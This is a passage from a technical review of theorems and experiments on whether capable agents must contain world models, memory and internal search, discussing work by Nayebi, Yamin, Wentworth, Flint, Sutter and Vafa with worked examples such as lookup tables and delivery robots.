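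Nayebi first applies this to fully observed worlds, using the same bets on "at most k" or "more than k" successes in N tries, but the failure rate only has to be low on average over every combination of state, action, outcome and k. To estimate a transition probability, we add up the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than k" for k from 0 to N, subtract 1/2 and divide by N. For the drawer, where the true probability is 0.35, a perfect agent bets on "more than k" for the first seven values of k, which gives an estimate of 6.5/20 = 0.325. An agent that always tosses a coin gives an estimate of exactly 1/2 for every transition in any world.

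If the average failure rate is at most δ̄, the average error in the recovered model is at most

2t × (the average of √(P(1 − P)/N)) + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/N,

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and we can choose any γ between 0 and 1/2. The first and last terms shrink as the number of tries grows, but δ̄/c doesn't. In the worst-case theorems, a fixed failure rate could be overcome by asking about more tries. An average can hide complete ignorance of a few transitions, and no number of tries will reveal what the agent doesn't know. In a world of 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, and an average failure rate of 1% is compatible with failing every bet about 20 of them.

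The weaker premise is still an improvement because it is much closer to what anyone could measure, and it can hold despite a few complete failures, like those in the experiment by Richens and colleagues.

Nayebi also shows that even a perfect model of this kind leaves some causal questions open. Suppose that in one world a hidden coin decides whether a lamp comes on, whatever the robot does. In a second world, pressing a button reverses the coin's result. In both worlds the lamp comes on half the time, with or without a press, so the transition probabilities are identical. But if the robot didn't press and the lamp came on, a press would have left it on in the first world and off in the second. A planner doesn't need to know this to choose its next action, so this limit matters little for the conjecture.

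### Tests about future observations

When states are hidden, an agent may be able to win a bet about a particular state without ever knowing it has won, as with Cifuentes's goals. Nayebi instead phrases the bets in terms of what the agent will observe. A test T consists of a sequence of actions and a set of observation sequences that count as success. Its probability after history h, written p_T(h), is the chance of success if someone carries out those actions from that point. The predictive state is the list of these probabilities for all the tests. This idea comes from earlier work on predictive-state representations, which describe a system's situation by predictions about its future instead of by hidden variables.

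This example uses two histories in the dark corridor, where a move succeeds with probability 0.9, and a test of moving right once and then reading "wall".

| History | Cell | Probability of "wall" after moving right | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read "open", moved right, read "wall" | 5 | 1 | "Wall" |
| Read "open", moved left, read "wall" | 1 | 0.1 | "Open" |

The last observation is the same in both histories, but the better bet is different. In a third history, the robot reaches cell 5 and then pushes right against the end wall. This history gives the same probabilities as the first on every possible test, so the robot can forget the extra push without any loss.

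In Nayebi's set-up, the agent reports its bet and the environment then carries out the test's actions, so the report has no effect on the world. This simplifies the mathematics, but these theorems, like Richens and Everitt's, are therefore about prediction rather than control.

The first theorem for hidden states applies the betting lemma. If the average failure rate is 2%, and in half of the bets the better side wins at least 75% of the time, the agent picks the wrong side in at most 6% of those bets. Nayebi also has to assume that some tests will probably succeed and others will probably fail. Otherwise an agent could do well by always giving the same answer, like the greenhouse regulator with the bolted shutter.

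These bets don't reveal the predictive state itself. Suppose a covered lamp is on with a probability r greater than 1/2, and the cover comes off at the next step. The probability of any test is then 0, 1 − r, r or 1, so even a perfect agent makes the same bets whether r is 0.6 or 0.9.

We can estimate r, the chance that the test succeeds, by offering the agent a choice between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries, whose chances run from 0.05 to 0.95 in equal steps, a perfect agent prefers the bet to six of them if r is 0.6 and to nine if r is 0.9. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of the estimate is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the agent's average failure rate. For ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for one with an average failure rate of 1%. If the predictions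 for a fixed set of tests change by a linear rule after each action and observation, we can also recover that rule.

Harwood and colleagues' objection to the drawer bets applies even more strongly to these lotteries. Nayebi accepts that the conclusion depends on the tasks, and that no theorem can prove an agent must make distinctions that its goals don't require.

### How far memory can merge histories

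The next theorem concerns the memory directly. Suppose the robot's memory is the same after the first two histories in the table, so it bets on "wall" with the same probability q after both. Its failure rate is 1 − q in cell 5 and 0.89q in cell 1. The average of the two is lowest when q = 1, where it is 0.44, so a robot whose memory merges these histories cannot do better however it bets.

For the general version, we draw pairs of histories that end in the same observation, and a test for each pair. A test separates a pair if its probability is at least 1/2 + γ after one history and at most 1/2 − γ after the other. Let A be the probability that the memory merges the pair we draw and that the test separates them. Then

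average failure rate ≥ A × c/2.

The proof is the same as for the robot. If the agent gives probability q to one side, it is wrong with probability 1 − q after one history and q after the other, and these add up to 1 for any q.

Wentworth's theorem about the forecaster's notes has a stronger conclusion than Nayebi's, but it requires exact optimality and the smallest possible memory. Nayebi's theorem requires neither, but it only sets a minimum on what the memory distinguishes. An agent that records its entire history always meets this minimum because it keeps all histories distinct, as does a lookup table with a row for every history.

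The bound also depends on how often a distinction matters. With γ = 0.4, an average failure rate of 1% limits A to about 2%. If only one test in a hundred separates two kinds of history, a memory that always merges them has an A of 1%, which is within the limit. A system that does well in ordinary conditions could therefore lack the memory it would need in a rare emergency.

Nayebi describes the required memory as "belief-like". It has to distinguish some of the histories that lead to different beliefs, but it doesn't have to contain any probabilities. In the corridor, a single bit is enough to separate the two ends.

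### Modules, regimes and convergence

Nayebi derives three corollaries by adding assumptions about the tests. The first assumes that the tests fall into distinct blocks, such as questions about the robot's location and questions about its battery, and that each block contains tests that separate some pairs of histories. If a block makes up a share p of all the tests, the probability of harmful merging within that block is at most 2δ̄/(pc). As the average failure rate falls to zero, the memory has to preserve the information needed for the tests in each block.

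Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", but it isn't the modularity that the conjecture needs. Suppose only two locations and two battery levels matter. The memory could have four states, numbered in any order, with no separate part for the location or the battery level, and still pass every test in both blocks. The proof uses the blocks only to split up an average, so the same bound holds however we group the tests. The corollary doesn't show that the memory has any subsystems, let alone the ones Wentworth asked for.

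The second corollary is about hidden regimes. For example, a robot's wheels might grip on dry days and slip on wet ones, so "moving right will change the reading" is a good bet only on dry days. The corollary assumes that, reasonably often, two regimes share the same last observation but reverse a confident bet on the same test. An agent with low regret must then have a memory that differs between the regimes when the difference affects the bet.

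Nayebi compares variables that track regimes to emotions, because emotions also persist and influence many activities at once, but stresses that the comparison is about function and makes no claim about feelings. The corollary does not show that an agent needs such a lasting variable, however. The robot could keep its last hundred readings and work out the regime again for each bet.

The third corollary is that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests have the same memory, up to a relabelling of its states. This needs two further assumptions. Each agent's memory must merge all histories that lead to the same confident bets. And for any two histories whose lists of confident bets differ, there must be a reasonable chance of drawing a test that separates them.

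The second assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose a bet counts as confident when one side wins at least 75% of the time. If the probability of rain is 0.9 after one history and 0.6 after another, only the first history gives a confident bet, so the lists differ. But "rain" is the better bet after both, so this test doesn't separate the two histories, and the assumption fails unless another test does.

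Nayebi connects the corollary to evidence that neural networks with different designs, and even networks and brains, come to represent things in similar ways. The corollary could explain part of that pattern, but real networks won't generally satisfy the first assumption, because ordinary training doesn't make a network discard everything it doesn't need.

### Agents that must work out where they are

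Yamin and colleagues study agents that act on the world rather than only forecasting it. The agent sees its current state and its goal, but it isn't told which of several environments it is in. The environment stays the same throughout an episode, and the agent can learn about it only from what happens during that episode.

Their main theorem assumes a bottleneck, a state that any nearly optimal policy passes through in both of two environments. At the bottleneck, the good actions in one environment are all bad in the other, and a bad action costs at least some amount g. Suppose a policy is within ε of the best possible value in each environment, and the chance of reaching the bottleneck is at least ρ. If we ignore discounting, the probability of a bad action there is at most

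η = ε/(ρg).

The policy chooses using only its memory and its goal, so the memory must usually differ between the environments. The total variation distance between the two distributions of memory states is at least 1 − 2η, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they never overlap. For example, if ρ = 0.8, g = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, then η = 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.8. If the two environments were equally likely, someone who saw only the agent's memory at the bottleneck could then identify the environment at least 90% of the time.

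Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in a small grid world called ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork and the agent's goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower arm. The controls for "up" and "down" work normally in one version and are swapped in the other. They trained each type of agent eight times, for 5,000 episodes each time. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the version from the agent's internal state at the fork, and a small network to predict the agent's next position from that state and its action.

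| Agent | Success rate | Version identified on later visits to the fork | Errors in predicting the next position (and without using the internal state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 50% | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Sees its last three observations and recent actions | 0.88 | 97% | 0.33 (0.47) |
| Recurrent network, observations only | 0.75 | 97% | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Recurrent network, observations and actions | 0.78 | 100% | 0.28 (0.48) |
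| No memory, told the version | 1.00 | Not tested | 0.00 (0.50) |
| Recurrent network, told the version | 0.78 | Not tested | 0.00 (0.52) |

The agents with memory did far better than the one without, and their internal states came to reflect the version. The differences between the memory agents are less informative, because the standard errors are around 0.1. The recurrent network that was given the version as input succeeded only 78% of the time, so training difficulties probably explain much of the shortfall. The memoryless agent did worse than a policy that always commits to one arm, which would succeed half the time. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to conflicting training signals, which made the agent dither at the fork.

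However, the theorem can't apply to any agent in ForkWorld. The corridor gives no clue about the controls, and the classifier did no better than chance when the agents first reached the fork. The best policy for either version passes the fork only once, on this first visit. Any single policy must therefore turn the wrong way at least half the time in one of the versions, which makes its shortfall too large for the theorem. The agents succeeded because a wrong turn wastes only a few steps. They entered an arm, saw which way they had moved, and turned back if it was the wrong arm. The experiment shows that agents that learn from a mistake retain what they learned, which is a weaker and less surprising result. If a sign halfway along the corridor showed which controls were in force, an agent could satisfy the theorem's premise.

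Yamin and colleagues compare the agent with a policy that already suits its environment, so their theorem covers only agents that can identify the environment with little loss before the choice that matters. This is still a better premise than Richens and Everitt's assumption that the agent is told about every change.

A second theorem shows that the memory determines approximate transition probabilities, including those for actions the agent doesn't take. It assumes that the memory also determines how valuable each action would be for a set of extra goals, each measuring some feature of the next state. Those values are already predictions about what each action will do. The theorem doesn't show that good performance requires a memory containing them, so it supports the conjecture much less than the first theorem does.

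### How much memory a task requires

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) studies how many distinctions a memory must hold when an agent with a fixed number of memory states makes a one-off decision. It proves that a group of histories can share a state, with a loss of at most ε, exactly when one action is within ε of the best for each of them.

Checking histories in pairs isn't enough to show that a whole group can share one memory state. Suppose one key opens doors A and B, another opens B and C, and a third opens A and C. An agent learns which door it will face, and later has to pick a key from memory. It can merge any two of the doors, because one key opens both, but no key opens all three. Pairwise checks are enough for a single choice between two actions, as in Nayebi's bets. The paper also proves that finding the best way to divide histories among a limited number of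 memory states is NP-complete, so training under a tight limit may well produce a worse division.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) proves that if we add tasks to a family, the coarsest state sufficient for all of them must still make every distinction the original family required. This supports the idea that variety in the environment class affects what a system must contain, but any added demand is for finer distinctions, which a longer lookup table can also provide.

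In *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026) prove a lower bound on the value that any controller with B bits of memory must lose in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The bound grows with how much value a wrong action loses, how often the controller reaches situations where the right action depends on the past, and how much uncertainty B bits leave about which action is right.

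In their tracking example, an object moves at random around a circle of K positions, and the controller earns 1 at each step for naming its position. With probability b, the current reading gives the position itself, and otherwise it gives only the latest movement. If no readings are lost, 2^B divides K, and each step's reward counts for d times as much as the one before, the smallest possible loss is

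(d(1 − b)/(1 − d)) × (1 − 2^B/K).

With 16 positions, b = 0.5 and d = 0.9, an ideal controller scores 10. The best controller with three bits of memory scores 2.25 less, and the best with four bits also scores 10.

The four-bit controller has to remember the object's last position, but it could do this in different ways. It could add each reported movement to the stored position, which is a small model of how the object moves. If the object moves at most one position at a time, the controller could instead look up the new position in a table of 48 rows, one for each combination of stored position and movement. Both designs distinguish the same 16 histories and score the same. Neither searches for anything, because naming a position doesn't affect where the object goes next.

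## What it means for a system to contain a world model

One of the two controllers that track an object around a circle does arithmetic, and the other uses a table. The table gives the correct result of every movement from every position, so it is hard to name anything that the arithmetic predicts and the table doesn't. Even so, only the controller that does arithmetic seems to contain a model of how the object moves. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term "world model" has no precise definition, and the word "contain" is at least as vague.

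### Four senses of "contain"

Suppose a taxi driver can reach any address in her town. We might mean four different things by saying that she has a map of it:

- Her behaviour reveals a map, so anyone who asked her for enough routes could draw it.
- Her internal states reveal a map, so a good enough brain scan would show which streets connect, whether or not she drives by this knowledge.
- She uses a map, so changing her brain's record of where a street leads would change her routes to match.
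- She keeps a map in a separate module, such as a satnav, and consults it when she has to choose a turning.

If we can recover a world model from a system's behaviour, we can also recover it from the system's internals, because a full description of a system is enough to work out how it behaves. Richens and colleagues make this point about neural networks. The policy is a function of the network's activations (the values its units take as it runs), so a model that we can recover from the policy must be encoded in the activations too. The reverse doesn't hold. Richens and colleagues accept that looking inside an agent could uncover knowledge that its planning errors hide, just as a driver might know the town well and still choose bad routes.

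The theorems about world models and memory fall under these senses as follows.

| Sense | Results |
|---|---|
| Behaviour reveals it | Conant and Ashby (though the "model" may be a constant); Richens and Everitt; Ceriscioli and Mohan; Richens and colleagues; Cifuentes; Harwood and colleagues (a few bits only); Nayebi on bets |
| Internal states reveal it | The internal model principle; Yamin and colleagues on transition probabilities |
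| The system uses it | Wentworth's repaired regulator theorem; Nayebi, Yamin and colleagues, and Kutay and colleagues on memory |
| A separate module holds it | None |

Under the internal model principle, a controller's states match those of its environment, but the states of Thobani's radioactive rock also match those of its environment, and the rock controls nothing. The memory theorems go further because they assume that the agent chooses its actions from its memory and its goal alone. If two memory states lead to different bets, swapping one for the other must change the bet, so the agent uses the difference between them. However, this conclusion depends on that assumption, and the difference needn't amount to a prediction of how the world responds to actions. Nayebi counts any internal mechanism that can determine the probabilities of the tests as a predictive world model, so a stored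 list of those probabilities would qualify.

### A lookup table that passes the recovery theorem

A theorem whose premise and conclusion concern only inputs and outputs holds for a lookup table if it holds for the agent the table copies. The 2025 recovery theorem is a good test case because, according to its paper's title, general agents *contain* world models.

In a world of 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 20 tries, the recovery algorithm can offer the agent 20 possible bets on each combination, and a table can store the right answers to all 40,000 bets in 5 kilobytes. The agent also needs directions to carry out the tries, and another 400 entries can give the action to take in each state to reach each of the others. An agent that reads its bets and directions from these tables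 will place every bet correctly, so the algorithm will return exactly the model that it would return for a perfect planner.

For the drawer that opens 35% of the time, the first seven of the table's 20 entries are "right", for "more than k", and the other thirteen are "left". We can recover the estimate of 7/20 from the point where the entries change, but the robot never uses that point. It reads only the entry for the bet it faces, such as k = 12. Now suppose someone oils the drawer, so that it opens 60% of the time. We would have to change the five entries from k = 7 to k = 11 one by one, whereas in a robot that calculates its bets from a stored probability, we would have to change only that number.

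These tables cover only the goals that the proof uses, while the theorem's premise covers every goal up to a given depth. A finite table can meet the full premise too, because the best action depends only on the current state and on how much of the goal the agent has achieved. The table therefore doesn't need a row for every history, which would make it infinite because the goals have no deadline. It is still enormous, since any set of state–action pairs can be a sub-goal and this world has 2^100 such sets. The theorem places no limit on size, so it applies to this table as well.

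Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a world model is encoded in the policy, but "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". They also make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. They count any accurate enough estimate of the transition function as a world model, wherever it is and whatever it does. The theorem therefore supports the title only in the sense that the model can be recovered from the agent's behaviour.

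A limit on the program's length would change this. Instead of 20 entries for the drawer, the robot could store the point at which the entries change, which takes 5 bits. With 200 tries, it would take 8 bits instead of 200. The shorter program stores an estimate of the probability and uses it in every bet about the drawer. Altair hopes that his cap on description length will have this kind of effect. But the effect is easy to get in this example because the best bets depend almost directly on the probabilities. With other goals, the shortest program might exploit something else, as the rule for stacking the blocks of "fruitcake" does.

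### Wentworth's test for a module

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth requires a world model in the strongest sense, a subsystem that exchanges information with everything else only through a defined interface. The model takes in observations, probably updating itself in response, and answers queries from the search process. Wentworth calls the exact form of these queries a wide-open question.

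The interface acts as a Markov blanket around the model. If W is the state of the model, R is the state of everything else and B is the set of messages that have passed between them, the condition is roughly

I(W; R | B) ≈ 0,

where I is the mutual information that remains once we know B. In other words, anyone who has a log of the messages learns nothing more about the model by examining the rest of the system. The condition is about information, so it tolerates accidents. Wentworth's example is a cosmic ray that flips a bit in his brain's world model. It crosses the boundary, but it is random noise and carries no signal from outside.

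A satnav comes close to passing this test. Its log contains the positions it received, the addresses the driver typed and the directions it gave. Once we know the log, knowing whether the driver is hungry doesn't help us predict the satnav's state. A driver who navigates from memory might fail the test, because hunger could make her remember the streets with restaurants better than the others.

The test also distinguishes the two chess programs. The search program has a routine that takes a position and a move and returns the next position, and the rest of the program interacts with it only through those inputs and outputs. The table program has no such part.

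The module must also answer queries about the world correctly, because a sealed box that exchanges no messages satisfies the blanket equation too. We also have to decide what counts as fixed. A satnav's map and a driver's memory both come from the same town, so if we didn't know which town it was, her memory would give us information about the map even if the log were empty. We therefore treat the town as given and consider only what varies during a journey. The same problem arises for a neural network, since the same training data shape all its parts.

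### Modelling and planning mixed together

Alex Flint, commenting on the post, described an agent that plans with world models but never stores one that represents its overall beliefs. He starts with an agent that has two separate processes. The first finds models that fit the observations, and the second finds a plan that does well according to those models. He assumes that both are some form of gradient descent, which improves something by repeatedly making small changes in the direction that raises its score fastest. The new agent starts with any plan and repeats three steps:

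1. Sample N world models.
2. Score each model by how well it fits the observations.
3. Adjust the plan slightly to suit each model, with larger adjustments for the models that scored higher.

If m(w) is the score of model w and V(plan, w) is how well the plan does in that model, the adjustment is

plan ← plan + η × Σ m(wᵢ) ∇V(plan, wᵢ),

where the sum is over the N sampled models and η sets the size of the steps. On average, this moves the plan in the same direction as if the agent had first worked out the probability of every model and then improved the plan's expected value. Flint concludes that the two agents should converge to the same plan.

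Suppose a robot has to drive to a dock that it can't see. The dock is either 10 or 30 metres away, and the robot's sensor readings are three times as likely if the dock is 30 metres away. The robot loses points equal to the square of the distance by which it misses. A conventional agent would work out that there is a 75% chance the dock is 30 metres away and then calculate the best plan, which is to drive 25 metres.

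Flint's agent starts with a plan of 0 metres and picks one of the two distances at random at each step. With η = 0.01, picking 30 moves the plan 6% of the way towards 30, and picking 10 moves it 2% of the way towards 10. When the plan is 25 metres, picking 30 adds 0.3 metres and picking 10 subtracts 0.3, so the plan hovers around 25, and it settles there if the steps gradually shrink. The robot's memory contains only the current plan and, for a moment, one guess about the distance with its score, and never the 75%.

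Flint argues that if we had only an agent's machine code, it might be very hard to tell which part was the model and which was the planning. He later added that not all of the best agents can be neatly separated into model and planning, because every agent that can be has an equally good counterpart that can't.

This is a good argument against requiring a stored model of the agent's overall beliefs, but it is less clear that the agent has no modules. We can identify the sampler, the scoring of models and the scoring of plans, and the planning step receives only a model and its score. By Wentworth's test, the sampler and the scoring of models could together count as a world model with an unusual interface. Flint suspected that he could entangle the parts further, but he didn't show how. His claim that the agents are equally good also holds only in the limit of unlimited time. As he says, the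 mixed agent will generally need more computation, so a premise that sets a deadline could exclude it.

For Flint, the interesting result would be a proof that the most efficient version must separate modelling from planning. The robot example shows why this might be true. If the mixed agent needs 1,000 steps to settle on a plan and has ten tasks that depend on the dock's position, it compares a model with its readings 10,000 times, while the conventional agent does so twice. The mixed agent could avoid nearly all of this work by storing the two scores, but those scores would then amount to a belief about where the dock is.

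This depends on the number of goals and models. With a million possible distances and only one task, scoring every model first would take much longer than sampling a thousand of them. A theorem of this kind would therefore need a premise about how many goals the agent pursues with the same knowledge, and perhaps about how quickly that knowledge goes out of date.

### When the mapping does the work

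A definition can also be so loose that almost any system counts as containing a world model. Philosophers ran into the same problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a particular program. An obvious answer is that the object runs the program if we can match its states to the program's states so that the two change in step.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, on this definition, a rock runs every program that takes no inputs and has finitely many states. Suppose the program alternates between states A and B. The rock's exact physical state is never the same twice, because it warms, cools and wears away. We can label its states during the first and third minutes "A", and its states during the second and fourth "B". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, as the program requires.

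David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the matching must also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. A program in state A goes to state B however it reached A, but Putnam's labels don't specify what the rock would have done if it had started out slightly warmer. Chalmers then found that this requirement was still too weak. Any object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it counts as running every program that takes no inputs. Similarly, an object counts as running a program with inputs and outputs if it behaves correctly, has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs. A lookup table with a dial attached would therefore count as running the search program. Chalmers solved this by describing a program's state as a list of parts and requiring a separate physical part for each item, with the right causal connections between them. This resembles Wentworth's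 demand for subsystems.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) illustrates its definition with a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. Roughly, the network uses a world model if an intermediate stage of its computation represents the state of the room, and that state is enough to determine the commands. Further conditions exclude cases where this follows trivially from the data or the task. The definition covers only the state of the world, and the paper leaves the effects of actions to later work.

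A common way to test whether a network uses a world model is to change its internal states and see whether its output changes as expected. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circular reasoning, since an agent that responds correctly to such changes must already have a causal model. This is a problem for a theorem that assumes the correct response, but not for an experiment that checks for it. A more serious worry they raise is that if researchers have to train a tool to find the model, part of the model might be in the tool rather than the network.

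Causal abstraction is a formal version of the test. Suppose a network sees two pairs of cards, each card red or blue, and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm works out L, whether the left pair matches, and R, whether the right pair does, and answers "yes" if L = R. To test whether the network works this way, we show it four red cards, for which the answer is "yes". We then replace the part of its internal state that supposedly holds L with the value that part takes when the left pair is one red card and one blue. If the network uses L, its answer should change to "no". An alignment map specifies which part of the internal state holds L, and researchers usually find it by training.

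A lookup table can pass this test. There are 16 ways to lay out the cards, so the table has 16 rows, and its internal state is the number of the row it is reading. We label each row with its values of L and R, and with a number from 1 to 4 to distinguish the four rows that share them. To change L, we move to the row whose label differs only in L. That row always stores the answer the algorithm would give, so the table passes every swap. But we had to check whether the cards matched to write the labels.

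Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this works very generally. If a network and an algorithm give the same answers, there is an alignment map under which the network passes the test for that algorithm. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- It is possible to list all the inputs, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer.
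- For every answer, each layer has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

An internal state that identifies the input also determines everything the algorithm would compute from it. After a swap, the map only has to choose an internal state that leads to the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

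This is awkward for the agent-like structure conjecture. A network that meets the other assumptions passes the test both for a planning algorithm and for a lookup table that gives the same answers. Without some restriction on the map, a test of whether a system uses a world model therefore measures only its behaviour.

The experiments go beyond the theorem, because the maps also worked on networks that couldn't do the task. In a version of the card problem with lists of numbers instead of cards, the most complex map made an untrained network give the algorithm's answer after more than 80% of swaps, when guessing would get about half. The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The model reads a sentence such as "Ann and Bob found a mango. Bob gave it to" and has to supply "Ann". The algorithm checks whether the names come in the same order the second time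 or are reversed. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, so the maps must have been doing much of the computation themselves.

One of several restrictions Sutter and colleagues discuss is to allow only linear maps, which rotate or reflect the internal states. Researchers had used the method this way before, but it assumes that networks store information in a linear form, which isn't always true. For the 410-million-parameter model, the score under linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, while a complex map scored nearly 100% throughout training. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding from this that the linear maps were finding something real. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so they too may have been learning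 the task.

Another restriction is that the map must work on new cases. The maps generalised to unseen test sentences but failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common.

One could also penalise long maps, as Altair penalises long policies. This would rule out the table of cards, since labelling its 16 rows takes 64 bits and the answers take only 16. In a network with one unit for L and another for R, the map would only have to name those two units. But we would still have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies an extra bit of map, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to make that trade-off.

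### Degrees of structure

Real systems will probably meet these definitions only in part. Altair allows for this with struct(π), a single number between 0 and 1. Dovetail's page *Agent* similarly says that the parts of an agent needn't be clearly separate, and that its world model may be mixed up with its planning. It suggests defining an ideal agent, then counting any system within some distance of it as an agent.

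The distance is hard to measure. If we compare behaviour, a lookup table scores the same as the planner it copies. If we compare internal workings, we need a map between the parts of the system and the parts of the ideal agent, and the score can depend heavily on which map we choose, as it did for the untrained Pythia models. A single score also combines different kinds of shortfall. A system with an accurate world model but no search might score the same as one that searches well with a poor model, although the two would fail in different situations.

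Measuring one component at a time may be easier. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for world models, using only a system's outputs. It studies worlds with finitely many states, in which each move is either illegal or leads to one definite next state. The usual test checks how often a trained model's next move is legal. A model that always allows exactly the legal moves has recovered the world completely, but one that is nearly always right may have learned almost nothing about it.

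Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Suppose a program ignores the board and picks a column at random. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, they are rarely full, so the program's move is legal in more than 99% of states.

A theorem about formal languages, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, suggests a better test. If two states are really different, some sequence of moves is legal from one and not from the other, although it may be long. Vafa and colleagues give a pair of boards for which the shortest such sequence has four moves, while about 10^28 sequences of 29 moves fail to tell them apart. They therefore check two things:

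- Compression: if two histories lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two histories lead to different states, the model should allow the sequences that are legal from only one of them after that history and not after the other.

The random program does badly at distinction because it allows the same continuations after every history, so it finds none of the sequences that separate two states.

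Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The transformers' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Their internal states also seemed to encode the taxi's current location. But they did much worse on compression and distinction. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from each transformer's directions included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The transformers' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

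On a street grid, "east, then north" and "north, then east" lead to the same corner. A transformer makes a compression error if it allows two more turns east after the first route but not after the second, because it then treats a street as existing or not depending on how the taxi arrived. The transformers also show that a system's representation of the current state, which is what Li and colleagues define, can be fairly accurate even when its implied transition function, here the map of the streets, is wrong.

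These results are compatible with the 2025 recovery theorem. Its error bound contains the factor √(P(1 − P)), which is zero when every turn has a definite result. In a town where every corner is reachable from every other, the street map could therefore be recovered exactly from any agent whose failure rate is below 100% on every one of the theorem's goals, so an agent whose implied map is wrong must fail completely at some of them. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the transformers, which took only a starting point and a destination, but it is consistent with their being very good at ordinary journeys without a coherent map and having trouble with detours.

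In 2025, Keyon Vafa and other colleagues followed this up by training transformers on planetary orbits. The transformers predicted the orbits well, but when adapted to related physics problems, they didn't apply Newton's laws and seemed to rely on rules of thumb specific to each task.

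## Search and planning inside the system

The conjecture requires a search process as well as a world model, because even a driver with a perfect map of Manhattan still has to find a route. The definition of search has to cover the ways capable systems actually plan, without including every device that responds to its surroundings.

### Four definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Garrabrant's tentative definition is narrower because the system must use a world model to judge which outputs lead to its goal. In Altair's description, a planning module "somehow identifies candidate actions" and predicts their outcomes with the world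 model, and a representation of the agent's values then selects an outcome. Wentworth does not specify how the search works, only that it takes any of a fairly broad range of problems or goals and returns a plan.

These definitions disagree about quite simple systems. We can compare a program that has a map of a maze, lists every route of up to twenty turns and keeps the shortest one that reaches the exit with a thermostat, a stored rule of thumb such as "take the turning that points towards the exit", and gradient descent.

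| Definition | Listing routes on a map | Thermostat | Stored rule of thumb | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Garrabrant | Yes | No | No | Only if a world model supplies the score |
| Altair | Yes | No | No | Only if a world model supplies the score and each small change counts as a candidate |
| Wentworth | Only if it accepts other destinations | Nearly | No | Yes, if it adjusts a plan |

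The thermostat fails the first three definitions because it never considers alternatives. It comes closer to meeting Wentworth's, since its dial sets a goal, which it acts to achieve. It falls short only because room temperatures are a narrow range of goals and turning on the heating barely counts as a plan.

Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers because these algorithms search through possible settings of a network's parameters. But gradient descent calculates which small change would improve the score fastest and makes that change, without listing alternatives. Good route-finders don't list complete routes either. A*, a standard one, extends partial routes, starting with those for which the distance covered plus the straight-line distance to the destination is smallest. *Searching for Search* argues that trying to describe this wider class of algorithms shows that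 we don't know what "search" is.

A planner may search over something other than a model of the world. In the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Tor Økland Barstad pointed out that we can often convert one problem into another. A delivery company might translate its routing problem into a list of true-or-false constraints and pass it to a general-purpose solver that contains nothing about roads. The solver searches over truth values, so it fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition more easily than Garrabrant's or Altair's.

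Wentworth's definition covers all of these methods, but it describes the search process by its inputs and outputs. A module that stores a route to every destination also takes in a goal and returns a plan, so the original problem of inferring structure from behaviour recurs within the module.

### Stored plans

Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with 30 rooms and 40 doors. Before it starts, an engineer runs a route-finder for every starting room and destination, and stores the next room on a shortest route in a table. The table has 30 × 29 = 870 entries of five bits each, so it takes just over half a kilobyte. The robot reads one entry in each room and always arrives by a shortest route.

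Anyone who can query the robot can draw a map of the building, because two rooms share a door exactly when the robot, told to go from one to the other, goes straight there. The policy therefore contains a perfect map in the sense of the recovery theorems, even though the engineer's computer did the planning once and the robot never plans a route itself.

A second robot stores the map and runs the route-finder in every room. The two robots behave identically until someone locks a door. If we tell the second robot about the lock, it deletes the door from its map and finds another way round. The first robot has nowhere to store this information, so it keeps going back to the locked door until someone recalculates its table.

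Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two familiar procedures, each of which derives one of three things (a policy, a goal and a world model) from the other two. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Their algorithm finds the world model from a policy and its goals. This shows how the three are related, but not which of them the system works out for itself. In the building example, the table robot has the policy and is given the goal, and only the person querying it works out the map.

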